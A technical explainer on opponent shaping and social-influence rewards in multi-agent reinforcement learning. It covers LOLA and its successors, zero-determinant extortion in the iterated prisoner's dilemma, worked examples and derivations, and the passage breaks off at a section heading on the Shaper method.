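# Opponent shaping and social-influence rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

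## Learning agents that react to one another

Opponent shaping and social-influence rewards are two families of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents built with these methods take account of their own effect on other agents, whereas most learning agents treat the others as part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour to influence what another agent learns. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving an agent an extra reward for changing what another agent does.

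Researchers working on opponent shaping and on social-influence rewards both hoped to get self-interested agents to cooperate, and both had some success. But an agent that can influence others can also do so in ways that harm them. Researchers usually call any other agent in the game an "opponent", even if it is a partner; "co-player" is more neutral.

### How a learning agent learns

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into an action or, more often, into a probability for each action. Its return is the sum of its rewards from some moment onwards, with a reward *k* steps away multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards therefore count for less, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets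 γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. Foerster and colleagues used γ = 0.96 for their main game, which on that interpretation lasts 25 rounds on average, long enough for a favour to be worth returning.

A policy usually has adjustable parameters, written θ, which in a neural network are the weights. A policy-gradient method estimates which small change in θ would raise the expected return, makes that change, and repeats. In practice, the agent plays many episodes and makes the actions that went well more probable. But a return of 50 doesn't show that an action was good if every action in that situation leads to about 50. Many methods therefore score an action by its advantage, which is the return expected after that action minus the return expected from the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable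 and the rest become less probable.

Now put two such agents in one game. Each agent's expected return *V* depends on both sets of numbers, and agent 1 updates like this:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇_θ₁ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇_θ₁ measures how *V*₁ responds to small changes in θ₁ with the co-player's θ₂ held constant. Foerster and colleagues call an agent a naive learner if it improves its own return this way, treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

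In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent's behavior can change because every agent is learning. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to take the left corridor because another robot always takes the right one. When the other robot starts trying the left, the first robot's deliveries slow down, although neither the building nor its own policy has changed. This is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the consequence formally: an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, and the usual convergence guarantees for single-agent learning no longer apply.

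Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that an agent's co-players learn partly from its actions, so the agent has some control over how its own environment changes over time. Opponent shaping is based on this observation. A naive learner has the same control, but its update rule ignores it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

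Researchers mostly test these ideas on social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets *R*, and if both defect, each gets *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The payoffs must satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. They must also satisfy 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

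With the conventional values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, which makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Each player then gets 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

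When the game is repeated, a move now can affect the co-player's later moves. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and if they value future rewards enough, neither can do better by deviating. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and the folk theorem shows that there are infinitely many other equilibria. Learning agents therefore need to reach a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

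Naive learners tend to reach a bad outcome. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of them averaged −1.98 a round in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. This is probably because an untrained co-player barely responds to how it is treated, and defection always earns more against a player that does not respond. Each agent would then learn to defect before the other had learned to reciprocate cooperation.

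A strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma often consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating on the opening move, and the chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). Tit-for-tat opens with 1 and continues with (1, 0, 1, 0). Unconditional defection is five zeros. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) writes it as (1, 0, 0, 1).

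Strategies of this form are called memory-one, and the restriction is less limiting than it seems. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that when the same game repeats indefinitely, a player with a long memory facing a player who remembers one round gets the same payoff that some memory-one strategy would have got. A longer record is still useful to an agent that has to work out what sort of co-player it is facing.

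One nuisance in reading this literature is that the payoffs vary from paper to paper.

| Source | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and Dyson | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Foerster and colleagues | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Murphy | −1 | −3 | 0 | −5 |

An average score is meaningful only relative to the same paper's scores for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For Meulemans and colleagues, an average score of 1 means full cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of language models as naive learners, and the models settled on mutual defection, which also gave each a score of 1.

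The simplest fix is to rescale the payoffs by subtracting *P* and dividing by *R* − *P*, so that mutual defection becomes 0 and mutual cooperation becomes 1. This shows, for instance, that Foerster's game and Meulemans's differ only by two points in every payoff. The games still aren't all identical after rescaling, because a lone defector gets 2 in the first three rows of the table but 1.5 in Murphy's, where the temptation to defect is therefore weaker.

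### Extortion

For a long time tit-for-tat's success suggested that doing well in the repeated game meant playing fair. Press and Dyson found strategies that do well by playing unfairly. Their worked example uses the conventional payoffs. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. It needs no further information and never adjusts. Here is what happens in the long run to three co-players, the middle one of which chooses its move by tossing a coin:

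| Co-player's behaviour | Co-player's average score | Extortioner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The co-player earns more the more it cooperates, so its best reply is to cooperate fully. But for every point it gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the extortioner gains three. When the co-player always cooperates, its surplus is about 0.91 and the extortioner's is about 2.73. The extortioner defects in 4 out of 11 rounds, which raises its own payoff but still leaves the co-player better off cooperating.

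The ratio of three holds whatever the co-player does. This follows from the difference between the extortioner's chance of cooperating next and its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The difference is −4/26 after CC, −13/26 after CD, +7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. Over a long game it must average zero, because the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates cannot keep rising or falling for ever.

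In the same four outcomes, the extortioner's payoff surplus over 1 is 2, −1, 4 and 0, and the co-player's is 2, 4, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times the co-player's surplus from the extortioner's gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. These are the earlier numbers multiplied by 26, so they also average to zero, which means the extortioner's average surplus is exactly three times the co-player's.

Press and Dyson reached this result by setting a certain determinant to zero, and they named the class zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat belongs to it, with a ratio of one. Ratios above three are possible, but as the ratio grows, a cooperating co-player's score falls towards 1 and its incentive to cooperate shrinks.

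A naive learner gives in to an extortioner, at least in the cases tried. Press and Dyson fixed the strategy of an extortioner with a ratio of five and let the co-player improve its own score in small steps. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended at its maximum score of 3.94 and the co-player at 1.59. They did not prove that this must always happen. They also pointed out that a co-player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, hurting both sides, in the hope of better terms. Refusal is useless if the extortioner never reconsiders its strategy.

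Extortioners do badly against each other. In a reply on the Edge website to Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak noted that if each player's strategy guarantees it twice what the other gets, both get nothing, which in the game above means the mutual-defection payoff. An extortioner therefore needs a supply of co-players that adapt to it, which matters wherever successful strategies spread. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) reports that extortioners fail in evolving populations unless the population is very small, and that selection replaces them with generous strategies.

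Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained to take account of a naive learner's updates learned to extort it without being programmed to, even when they began by always defecting. When two such agents then trained against each other with the same objective, their extortion turned into cooperation.

### Acting on what a co-player learns, or on what it does next

In opponent shaping, an agent called the shaper is trained to act so that its co-player's future updates move the co-player's policy toward one that benefits the shaper. The original method, LOLA, adds a term for the co-player's anticipated next update to the shaper's learning rule. Later methods let the shaper play through many of the co-player's updates and learn from the total reward. In both cases, the gain comes after the co-player has changed, so it can be worth giving up reward in the meantime.

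An influence reward gives an agent a bonus that grows with how far its action or message shifts the probabilities of a co-player's next action. The co-player's policy need not change. For example, if one agent moves only when it has spotted food, and a second agent follows whenever the first one moves, the first has influence even if neither learns anything more.

A shaper receives only the game's reward, so it has reason to influence a co-player only when doing so increases that reward. An agent with an influence reward also receives a bonus for changing a co-player's behavior, whether the change helps or harms the co-player. Jaques and colleagues saw more cooperation in their experiments but acknowledged that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

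A modern sequence model can adapt within an episode, using the history it has observed, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained new agents against a frozen model of this sort. The new agents learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt to whomever it was playing.

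### Three questions to ask of a result

Whether a shaper is better off depends on the baseline. An extortioner that scores 3.73 does better than it would under either mutual defection (1) or mutual cooperation (3). A shaper that raises its score from 1 to 2.5 does better than under mutual defection but worse than under mutual cooperation.

Descriptions of the same result differ on whether the shaper leaves its co-player better or worse off, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the shaper. The extorted co-player gets 1.91. That is nearly double what it would get from mutual defection with another naive learner, but more than a third less than it would get from steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player. "Exploitation" can mean that the co-player ends up worse off than it otherwise would, or only that the split is unfair, and extortion can be unfair while still leaving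 the co-player better off than before.

How predictable a co-player is can depend on whether the observer knows the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the agent picks its moves by tossing a coin and the co-player copies the agent's last move. An observer who sees only the co-player will guess right half the time, while one who also knows the agent's last move will be right every time. Predictability given the agent's behaviour, or conditional predictability, is closest to what an influence reward encourages. Scores don't measure predictability. Two players who always defect score 1 each and two who always cooperate score 3 each, but an observer can predict both pairs perfectly.

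## Derivations: differentiating through a co-player's learning step

A naive learner improves its return against the co-player's current policy, whereas an agent that uses LOLA improves its return against the policy the co-player will have after one more learning step. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus, and several later methods fix problems with its assumptions.

### The LOLA update

Agent 1's expected return is *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues replace this objective with

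*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 is about to make. If the change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇_θ₂ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The second term is positive when agent 2 is about to move in a direction that suits agent 1.

The next step is to say what Δθ₂ is. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η:

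Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ *V*₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1's own parameters appear on the right-hand side. By changing θ₁, agent 1 changes what agent 2 learns next.

It remains to differentiate the objective with respect to θ₁. The first part gives the ordinary naive gradient. The second part is a product, so it gives two terms:

- η (∇_θ₂ *V*₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂ *V*₂, which measures how θ₁ alters agent 2's step, weighted by how much that step matters to agent 1.
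- (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂ *V*₁, which takes agent 2's step as given and measures how θ₁ alters the step's value to agent 1.

Foerster and colleagues kept the first term and dropped the second, because they wanted to study the shaping of the co-player's learning. They left the effect of the second term to future work. The LOLA update is therefore

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇_θ₁ *V*₁ + δη (∇_θ₂ *V*₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂ *V*₂

The last term, the shaping term, contains the matrix of cross-derivatives ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂ *V*₂. Each entry gives how much a small change in one of agent 1's parameters changes one component of the gradient that agent 2 follows. When both agents use this rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually learn tit-for-tat.

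Some later versions skip the Taylor expansion. They compute agent 2's step explicitly and differentiate through it, which keeps both terms. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, report that this generally works better and more consistently. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, found that the two versions learned different behaviour in only one game, Chicken, where two drivers head for each other. At high values of η, agents trained with the Taylor version crashed, while those trained with the exact version swerved.

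### What the agent has to know

In the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, each policy is five probabilities, and an agent can calculate *V*₁, *V*₂ and all their derivatives exactly. In larger games it has to estimate them from sampled episodes. For the cross-derivatives, Foerster and colleagues use

∇_θ₁∇_θ₂ *V*₂ = E[ Σ_t γ^*t* *r*₂(*t*) · *G*₁(*t*) *G*₂(*t*)ᵀ ]

Here *r*₂(*t*) is agent 2's reward at step *t*. *G*₁(*t*) is the sum, over all steps up to *t*, of the gradient of the log-probability of agent 1's action, and *G*₂(*t*) is the same for agent 2. The gradient of an action's log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The formula therefore multiplies each of agent 2's rewards by two directions, one for each agent, that would make that agent's actions up to that step more likely. It leaves out later actions because they can't have affected the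 reward. Each agent has a separate factor because the agents draw their actions independently.

This estimator is correct on average but noisy. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes.

To use these formulas, agent 1 must know agent 2's rewards, parameters θ₂, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues relax one of these requirements by letting agent 1 estimate θ₂ as the parameters that make agent 2's observed actions most likely. Agent 1 still needs the rewards and still assumes that agent 2 takes naive gradient steps.

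### A worked example: help and return

Consider a game small enough to solve by hand. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other agent 2. Agent 2 moves first and helps with probability *y*. If it helps, agent 1 returns the help with probability *x*. The expected payoffs are

*V*₁ = 2*y* − *xy*
*V*₂ = 2*xy* − *y*

If both always help, each gets 1. Suppose two naive learners start at *x* = *y* = 0.5 and take small steps. Agent 1's slope is −*y* because returning help only lowers its own payoff, so *x* falls. Agent 2's slope is 2*x* − 1, which turns negative as soon as *x* drops below 0.5, so *y* falls too. When *x* is about 0.15, *y* reaches zero. There is then no help to return, and both agents get 0.

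Suppose instead that agent 1 uses LOLA and agent 2 stays naive. The ingredients of the shaping term are ∂*V*₁/∂*y* = 2 − *x* and ∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y* = 2. Agent 1's gradient becomes

−*y* + 2η(2 − *x*)

The first part still pulls *x* down. The second pushes it up, because returning more help teaches agent 2 to help more. Agent 2 stops changing when 2*x* − 1 = 0, so *x* = 0.5. At that value, agent 1 stops changing when *y* = 2η(2 − 0.5) = 3η. With η = 0.3, the resting point is *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.9, where agent 1 gets 1.8 − 0.45 = 1.35 and agent 2 gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The term that Foerster and colleagues dropped would be −η(2*x* − 1) here. It is zero at *x* = 0.5, so restoring it would not move the resting point.

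Agent 1 takes the whole surplus because agent 2, a naive learner, stops adjusting its help when a little more would neither raise nor lower its payoff. At that point, each act of help lowers agent 2's payoff by 1 and brings back 2 half the time, so its average gain is zero. Agent 1 has no reason to return more than this, and if it returned less, agent 2 would withdraw its help.

Agent 2 gets 0, the same as with a naive partner and less than the 1 it would get under full mutual help. If the split were any more unequal, agent 2 would do better by not helping at all.

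The result also depends on η, the learning rate that agent 1 assumes for agent 2, which Willi and colleagues call the look-ahead rate. The pair above settles only if agent 2's actual learning rate is smaller than η. If the two rates are equal, the pair keeps circling the resting point.

When η is raised to 0.5, agent 2 helps all the time, agent 1 returns all of that help, and each gets 1. This fair outcome results from an error in agent 1's formula, which predicts that returning more help will make agent 2 help more, even though agent 2 is already helping at the maximum rate.

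Shaping also needs a nonzero cross-derivative. Suppose agent 1 helps with probability *x* regardless of what agent 2 does, and agent 2 helps with probability *y*. Then *V*₁ = 2*y* − *x* and *V*₂ = 2*x* − *y*. Agent 2 benefits from agent 1's help, but ∂*V*₂/∂*y* is −1 whatever agent 1 does. The cross-derivative is therefore zero, so the LOLA update is the same as the naive one and both agents stop helping.

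Apart from a constant, these are the payoffs for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used. In the repeated game, agent 1 can make its next move depend on agent 2's last one, which produces the cross-derivative. Agent 1 can shape agent 2's learning only if it can change how much agent 2 gains by switching actions, and not just agent 2's overall payoff.

### LOLA can miss stable fixed points

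A fixed point of a game is a set of parameters at which every agent's own gradient is zero, so naive learners that reach it stay there. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) showed that LOLA agents may leave it. Agent 2's anticipated step is zero there, but the shaping term may still push agent 1 away.

Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways and push with forces *x* and *y*. One rider minimises the loss (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and the other minimises (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*, where a loss is a negated payoff. Each wants the two forces to roughly cancel, but also wants to be the one pedalling forwards. The fixed points are all the pairs with *x* + *y* = 1, where the two losses sum to zero.

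Each LOLA rider calculates that pushing harder will make the other ease off, so both push harder. In the version that Letcher and colleagues analysed, which restores the dropped term, the riders can settle only where *x* + *y* = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). At η = 0.1 this sum is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

An agent that uses the dropped term without the shaping term takes account of the co-player's next step but treats that step as beyond its control. Letcher and colleagues call this older method LookAhead. It stays at fixed points because the anticipated step there is zero. However, LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

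Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) combines the two methods by adding the shaping term, multiplied by a number *p* between 0 and 1, to the LookAhead update. Two rules set *p* at each step. The first reduces *p* whenever full shaping would turn the combined update against the LookAhead direction. The second caps *p* at the squared length of the agents' combined gradient when that gradient is short, so that shaping fades out near a fixed point.

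The theorems require losses that are three times continuously differentiable and a sufficiently small step size. They also use a matrix *H*, which records how each agent's loss gradient changes with every agent's parameters. A fixed point is stable if *H* is positive semi-definite there, and it is a strict saddle if *H* has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, which means that naive learners would drift away from it in some direction. Letcher and colleagues proved that:

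- SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and *H* is invertible there.
- If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
- From a random start near a strict saddle, SOS has zero probability of converging to it.

None of this guarantees convergence from an arbitrary start. The tandem game does not meet the first theorem's condition, because its fixed points form a line and *H* is not invertible. SOS still reached that line in the experiments, with an average loss of 0.

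However, SOS's stability excludes some outcomes that LOLA can reach. In the help-and-return game, LOLA's resting point is not a fixed point. Agent 1's own slope there is −0.9, so it would gain by returning less help if agent 2 didn't react. The second theorem rules out such resting points when every agent uses SOS. This matters little in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since tit-for-tat is already an equilibrium, and SOS did about as well there as LOLA.

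### Two LOLA agents misjudge each other

LOLA correctly predicts its co-player's learning step only if the co-player is a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, each predicts a naive step from the other, so both predictions are wrong. Willi and colleagues call this inconsistency.

One response is to use higher-order LOLA. A second-order agent assumes that its co-player is an ordinary LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order co-player, and so on. Willi and colleagues proved that if the updates and their derivatives converge as the order rises, the limit is consistent. But they don't always converge. In the tandem game with η = 1, part of the update doubles with each order. Each order also needs higher derivatives than the last, which take a lot of computation.

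Consistency itself has a short definition. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the two agents' updates, each depending on both agents' parameters. They are consistent if, for all θ₁ and θ₂,

*f*₁ = η ∇_θ₁ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + *f*₂)
*f*₂ = η ∇_θ₂ *V*₂(θ₁ + *f*₁, θ₂)

Each agent then takes a gradient step that correctly accounts for the step the other actually takes, including how the other's step depends on the first agent's parameters. Consistent LOLA (COLA) searches for such a pair directly and needs only second derivatives. Two neural networks represent *f*₁ and *f*₂, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation over many sampled parameter values. The trained networks then supply the updates for the agents' policies.

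Willi and colleagues disproved an earlier suspicion that inconsistency also causes LOLA to miss stable fixed points. In the tandem game with η = 1, the updates *f*₁ = *f*₂ = −2(*x* + *y* + 1) satisfy both equations, so the agents anticipate each other perfectly, but the updates move each rider by −4 at every fixed point, where *x* + *y* = 1. For any positive η, no pair of consistent linear updates preserves more than one of the game's infinitely many fixed points.

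Consistent pairs aren't unique, so if the two agents take their updates from different pairs, their forecasts can be wrong again. In practice, COLA's solutions were similar across training runs.

Consistency does seem to improve robustness to a high look-ahead rate. In a game with losses *xy* and −*xy*, LOLA and SOS diverge from the equilibrium at zero whenever η is above 1. This doesn't contradict the SOS theorems, which cover only small steps. Willi and colleagues proved that a consistent linear update converges for every positive η, and faster as η grows.

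In the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the uneven offer, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the even split at a high look-ahead rate, while every method tested reached the uneven split at a low rate. As in the help-and-return game, the fairness of the outcome depended on an assumed learning rate.

### The same behaviour with different parameters

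A gradient step depends on how the policy is parameterized. Suppose agent 2 in the help-and-return game stores the number *z* = 2*y* instead of *y*. It can still behave in all the same ways, but with the same learning rate, a gradient step on *z* changes *y* by only a quarter as much, so the shaping term also shrinks to a quarter. With η = 0.3, the pair settles at *y* = 0.225, and agent 1 gets 0.34 instead of 1.35.

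Here agent 1 could compensate by using a larger η. With a neural network there is no single number to adjust. The problem is worse if agent 1 has to infer agent 2's policy by watching it, because many different weight settings produce exactly the same behaviour, and LOLA can give a different update for each.

Zhao and colleagues showed that the choice of policy parameters can determine what the agents learn. In the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, they mixed each agent's five parameters with an invertible linear map, which leaves every policy available. LOLA always found tit-for-tat with the ordinary parameters and some tuning, but never with the mixed ones.

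Their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of an update by how much behaviour changes. In place of a gradient step, each agent solves a small optimisation problem:

π₁′ = the policy π that maximises *V*₁(π, π₂′(π)) − β₁ *D*(π₁, π)
π₂′(π) = the policy ρ that maximises *V*₂(π, ρ) − β₂ *D*(π₂, ρ)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the current policies, *D* measures how far apart two policies' action probabilities are, and β₁ and β₂ set the penalty for moving away from the current policies. Agent 1 picks its new policy by accounting for agent 2's response, which is also a penalised policy improvement.

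Zhao and colleagues proved that the update doesn't depend on the parameterisation. If two pairs of agents behave identically before the update, they behave identically after it. The proof is short because the equations refer only to policies, not parameters. It assumes that each maximisation has a single solution. Taken literally, that excludes ordinary neural networks, where many weight settings give the same policy. The argument still works if all the best settings produce the same behaviour, but fails if different policies tie for best.

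LOLA is an approximation to POLA obtained by replacing *D* with the squared distance between parameters and the returns with linear approximations. Exact POLA is usually impossible to compute, so practical versions take repeated gradient steps on the two problems. They are therefore only approximately independent of the parameterisation, and they usually need many simulated episodes for each update.

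A POLA agent still assumes that its co-player isn't shaping it in return. COLA's definition of consistency relies on gradients, so it brings back the dependence on the parameterisation.

### Paying the co-player

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, an agent that can influence its co-players more directly by giving them rewards. Alongside its ordinary policy, LIO has an incentive function that takes the co-players' actions as input and outputs a reward for each co-player. The co-players add these to their own rewards and take a learning step. LIO then plays another episode with the updated co-players, measures its own return, and differentiates through their learning step to find how it should have rewarded them. Its objective also includes a penalty for the rewards it gives. LOLA, by contrast, predicts the co-player's step before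 it happens and can influence it only through its ordinary actions.

Payments create the cross-derivative that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma lacks. If agent 1 pays *c* for cooperation and *d* for defection, agent 2's slope changes from −1 to *c* − *d* − 1, and agent 1 controls *c* and *d*. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game. The proof assumes exact gradients, policies without memory, and payments that cost the giver nothing. The last assumption matters because it lets each agent keep raising *c* and lowering *d*.

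When only one agent can give rewards, the outcome is less fair. Yang and colleagues paired LIO with a plain policy-gradient learner, and LIO defected while rewarding the learner for cooperating. Under the game's payoffs, a reward of just over 1 is enough to get the learner to cooperate. That would leave the learner with about −2, as under mutual defection, so it could again get almost none of the gain. Yang and colleagues say it is an open question how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function.

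*D3C* (2020) objects on practical grounds that each LIO agent needs access to every other agent's policy, incentive function and return. Yang and colleagues built a version that estimates co-players' policies from their actions, but it still needs access to their observations and rewards.

### Co-players with unknown learning rules

These results assume that agent 2 has known payoffs and learns by a known kind of step. Neither a person nor a sequence model that adapts in context takes a gradient step that agent 1 could differentiate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) distinguishes methods that assume a learning algorithm, such as LOLA, from methods that treat the co-player's whole course of learning as a larger game. It also describes Advantage Alignment, which shapes the co-player through a modified advantage.

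*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) examined how much an agent has to know about a learner to steer it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar assume only that the learner has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well on average as the best single fixed action would have done. The steering agent aims for its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to one fixed policy and letting the learner respond as well as it can. In the help-and-return game this value is 1.5, which agent 1 earns by committing to return half of the help. Agent 2 is then indifferent between helping and not helping, and helps every time.

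Because agent 2 is indifferent, it could also stop helping without incurring regret, so agent 1 has to offer slightly more. If agent 1 returns 51% of the help, it gets 1.49 and agent 2 gets 0.02. Earlier work had shown that, under mild assumptions, a steering agent that knows the learner's payoffs can use this kind of approach to get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

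Zhang and colleagues proved that no method works in general when the steering agent doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They constructed two games that differ only in those payoffs. Whatever the steering agent does, there is a no-regret learner against which it falls short of its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the games. This holds even if the steering agent knows that it is playing one of these two games. It could steer the learner in either game if it knew which one it was playing, but it can't reliably learn that from the learner's behaviour.

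Agent 1 can get round this if it knows something about agent 2's learning rule. Suppose agent 1 doesn't know whether helping lowers agent 2's payoff by 1 or by 1.5. Agent 2 will keep helping if agent 1 returns more than 50% of the help in the first case, or more than 75% in the second. If agent 2 always shifts towards whatever would have given it a higher payoff in the last round, agent 1 can try a rate, see whether help rises or falls, and narrow down the threshold by repeated halving. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works in games with two actions each, provided that the learner also has no regret and that neither of its actions is best only in a vanishingly small range of cases. They proved a similar result for larger games when the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent and the steering agent knows the learner's step sizes and regulariser, the function that penalises large changes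 of policy.

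## Derivations: shaping without a model of the co-player's gradient

LOLA differentiates through a formula for the co-player's next learning step, which produces noisy second derivatives. Later methods avoid this in two ways. M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG train against a co-player while it learns, and treat its learning as part of the environment. LOQA and Advantage Alignment assume that the co-player favours the actions with the highest expected return for itself, and they change which actions those are without representing its learning steps.

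### M-FOS: a game whose moves are policies

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a second game on top of the ordinary one. One step of this meta-game is a whole episode of the ordinary game, after which the co-player learns. The meta-game has four parts:

- The state is the set of policy parameters that all the agents used in the last episode.
- The action is the agent's own policy for the next episode.
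- The reward is the agent's return in that episode.
- The transition rule, which produces the next state, includes the co-player's learning algorithm.

A run of *M* episodes forms a meta-episode, and M-FOS looks for a meta-policy (a rule for choosing policies) that maximises

E[ Σ_*m* *V*₁(θ₁(*m*), θ₂(*m*)) ]

where θ₁(*m*) and θ₂(*m*) are the two agents' parameters in episode *m*. The meta-policy's own weights change only after a meta-episode ends. The co-player then starts again from fresh random parameters.

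The help-and-return game from the previous section is a small example. Agent 2 helps with probability *y*, agent 1 returns the help with probability *x*, and agent 1 earns 2*y* − *xy*. The meta-state is the pair (*x*, *y*), the meta-action is the next *x*, and agent 2's learning step adds α(2*x* − 1) to *y*. Suppose α = 0.1, *y* starts at 0.5 and a meta-episode lasts 20 episodes. Agent 1 could return all help for five episodes, which raises *y* to 1, then return half of it for twelve episodes and none in the last three. Agent 1 would earn 26.9 in total and agent 2 would earn 0.8, whereas each would have earned 20 if both had helped throughout.

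LOLA looks one step ahead, so it cannot plan such a sequence. M-FOS can find one by trial and error, because the later gains count towards the total it maximises. It needs no derivative of the co-player's learning rule and no access to the co-player's rewards. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with two general-purpose methods: a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights and keeps the best-performing versions, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy.

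In small games such as the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, the meta-policy is a plain neural network. It takes in both agents' cooperation probabilities from the last episode and outputs the agent's own five probabilities for the next one, so the agent does see the co-player's parameters. Using parameters as input becomes impractical once the policies are neural networks with thousands of weights. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the alternative of using records of past play as the meta-state, if they represent the policies well enough.

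Lu and colleagues took this approach in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a small grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Their agent has an upper and a lower recurrent network, each with an internal memory that it updates at every step. The upper network processes the batch of games from the last episode and outputs a short vector. The lower network chooses the moves, using this vector as an extra input that stays fixed during the episode, and clears its memory when the episode ends. PPO trains the two networks together.

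Meulemans and colleagues point out that the meta-game is an ordinary single-agent problem only while the co-player's learning algorithm stays the same. If the co-player is also an M-FOS agent, its meta-policy changes during training and the environment is non-stationary again. This setup still avoids the infinite regress of higher-order LOLA, because neither agent differentiates through the other's learning. But the result depends heavily on how the two agents are initialized, so Lu and colleagues paired each agent only with naive learners at first and gradually replaced these learners with other M-FOS agents. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, training against naive learners commonly leads M-FOS to exploit them, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other leads to reciprocity.

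### Shaper: one network with two kinds of memory

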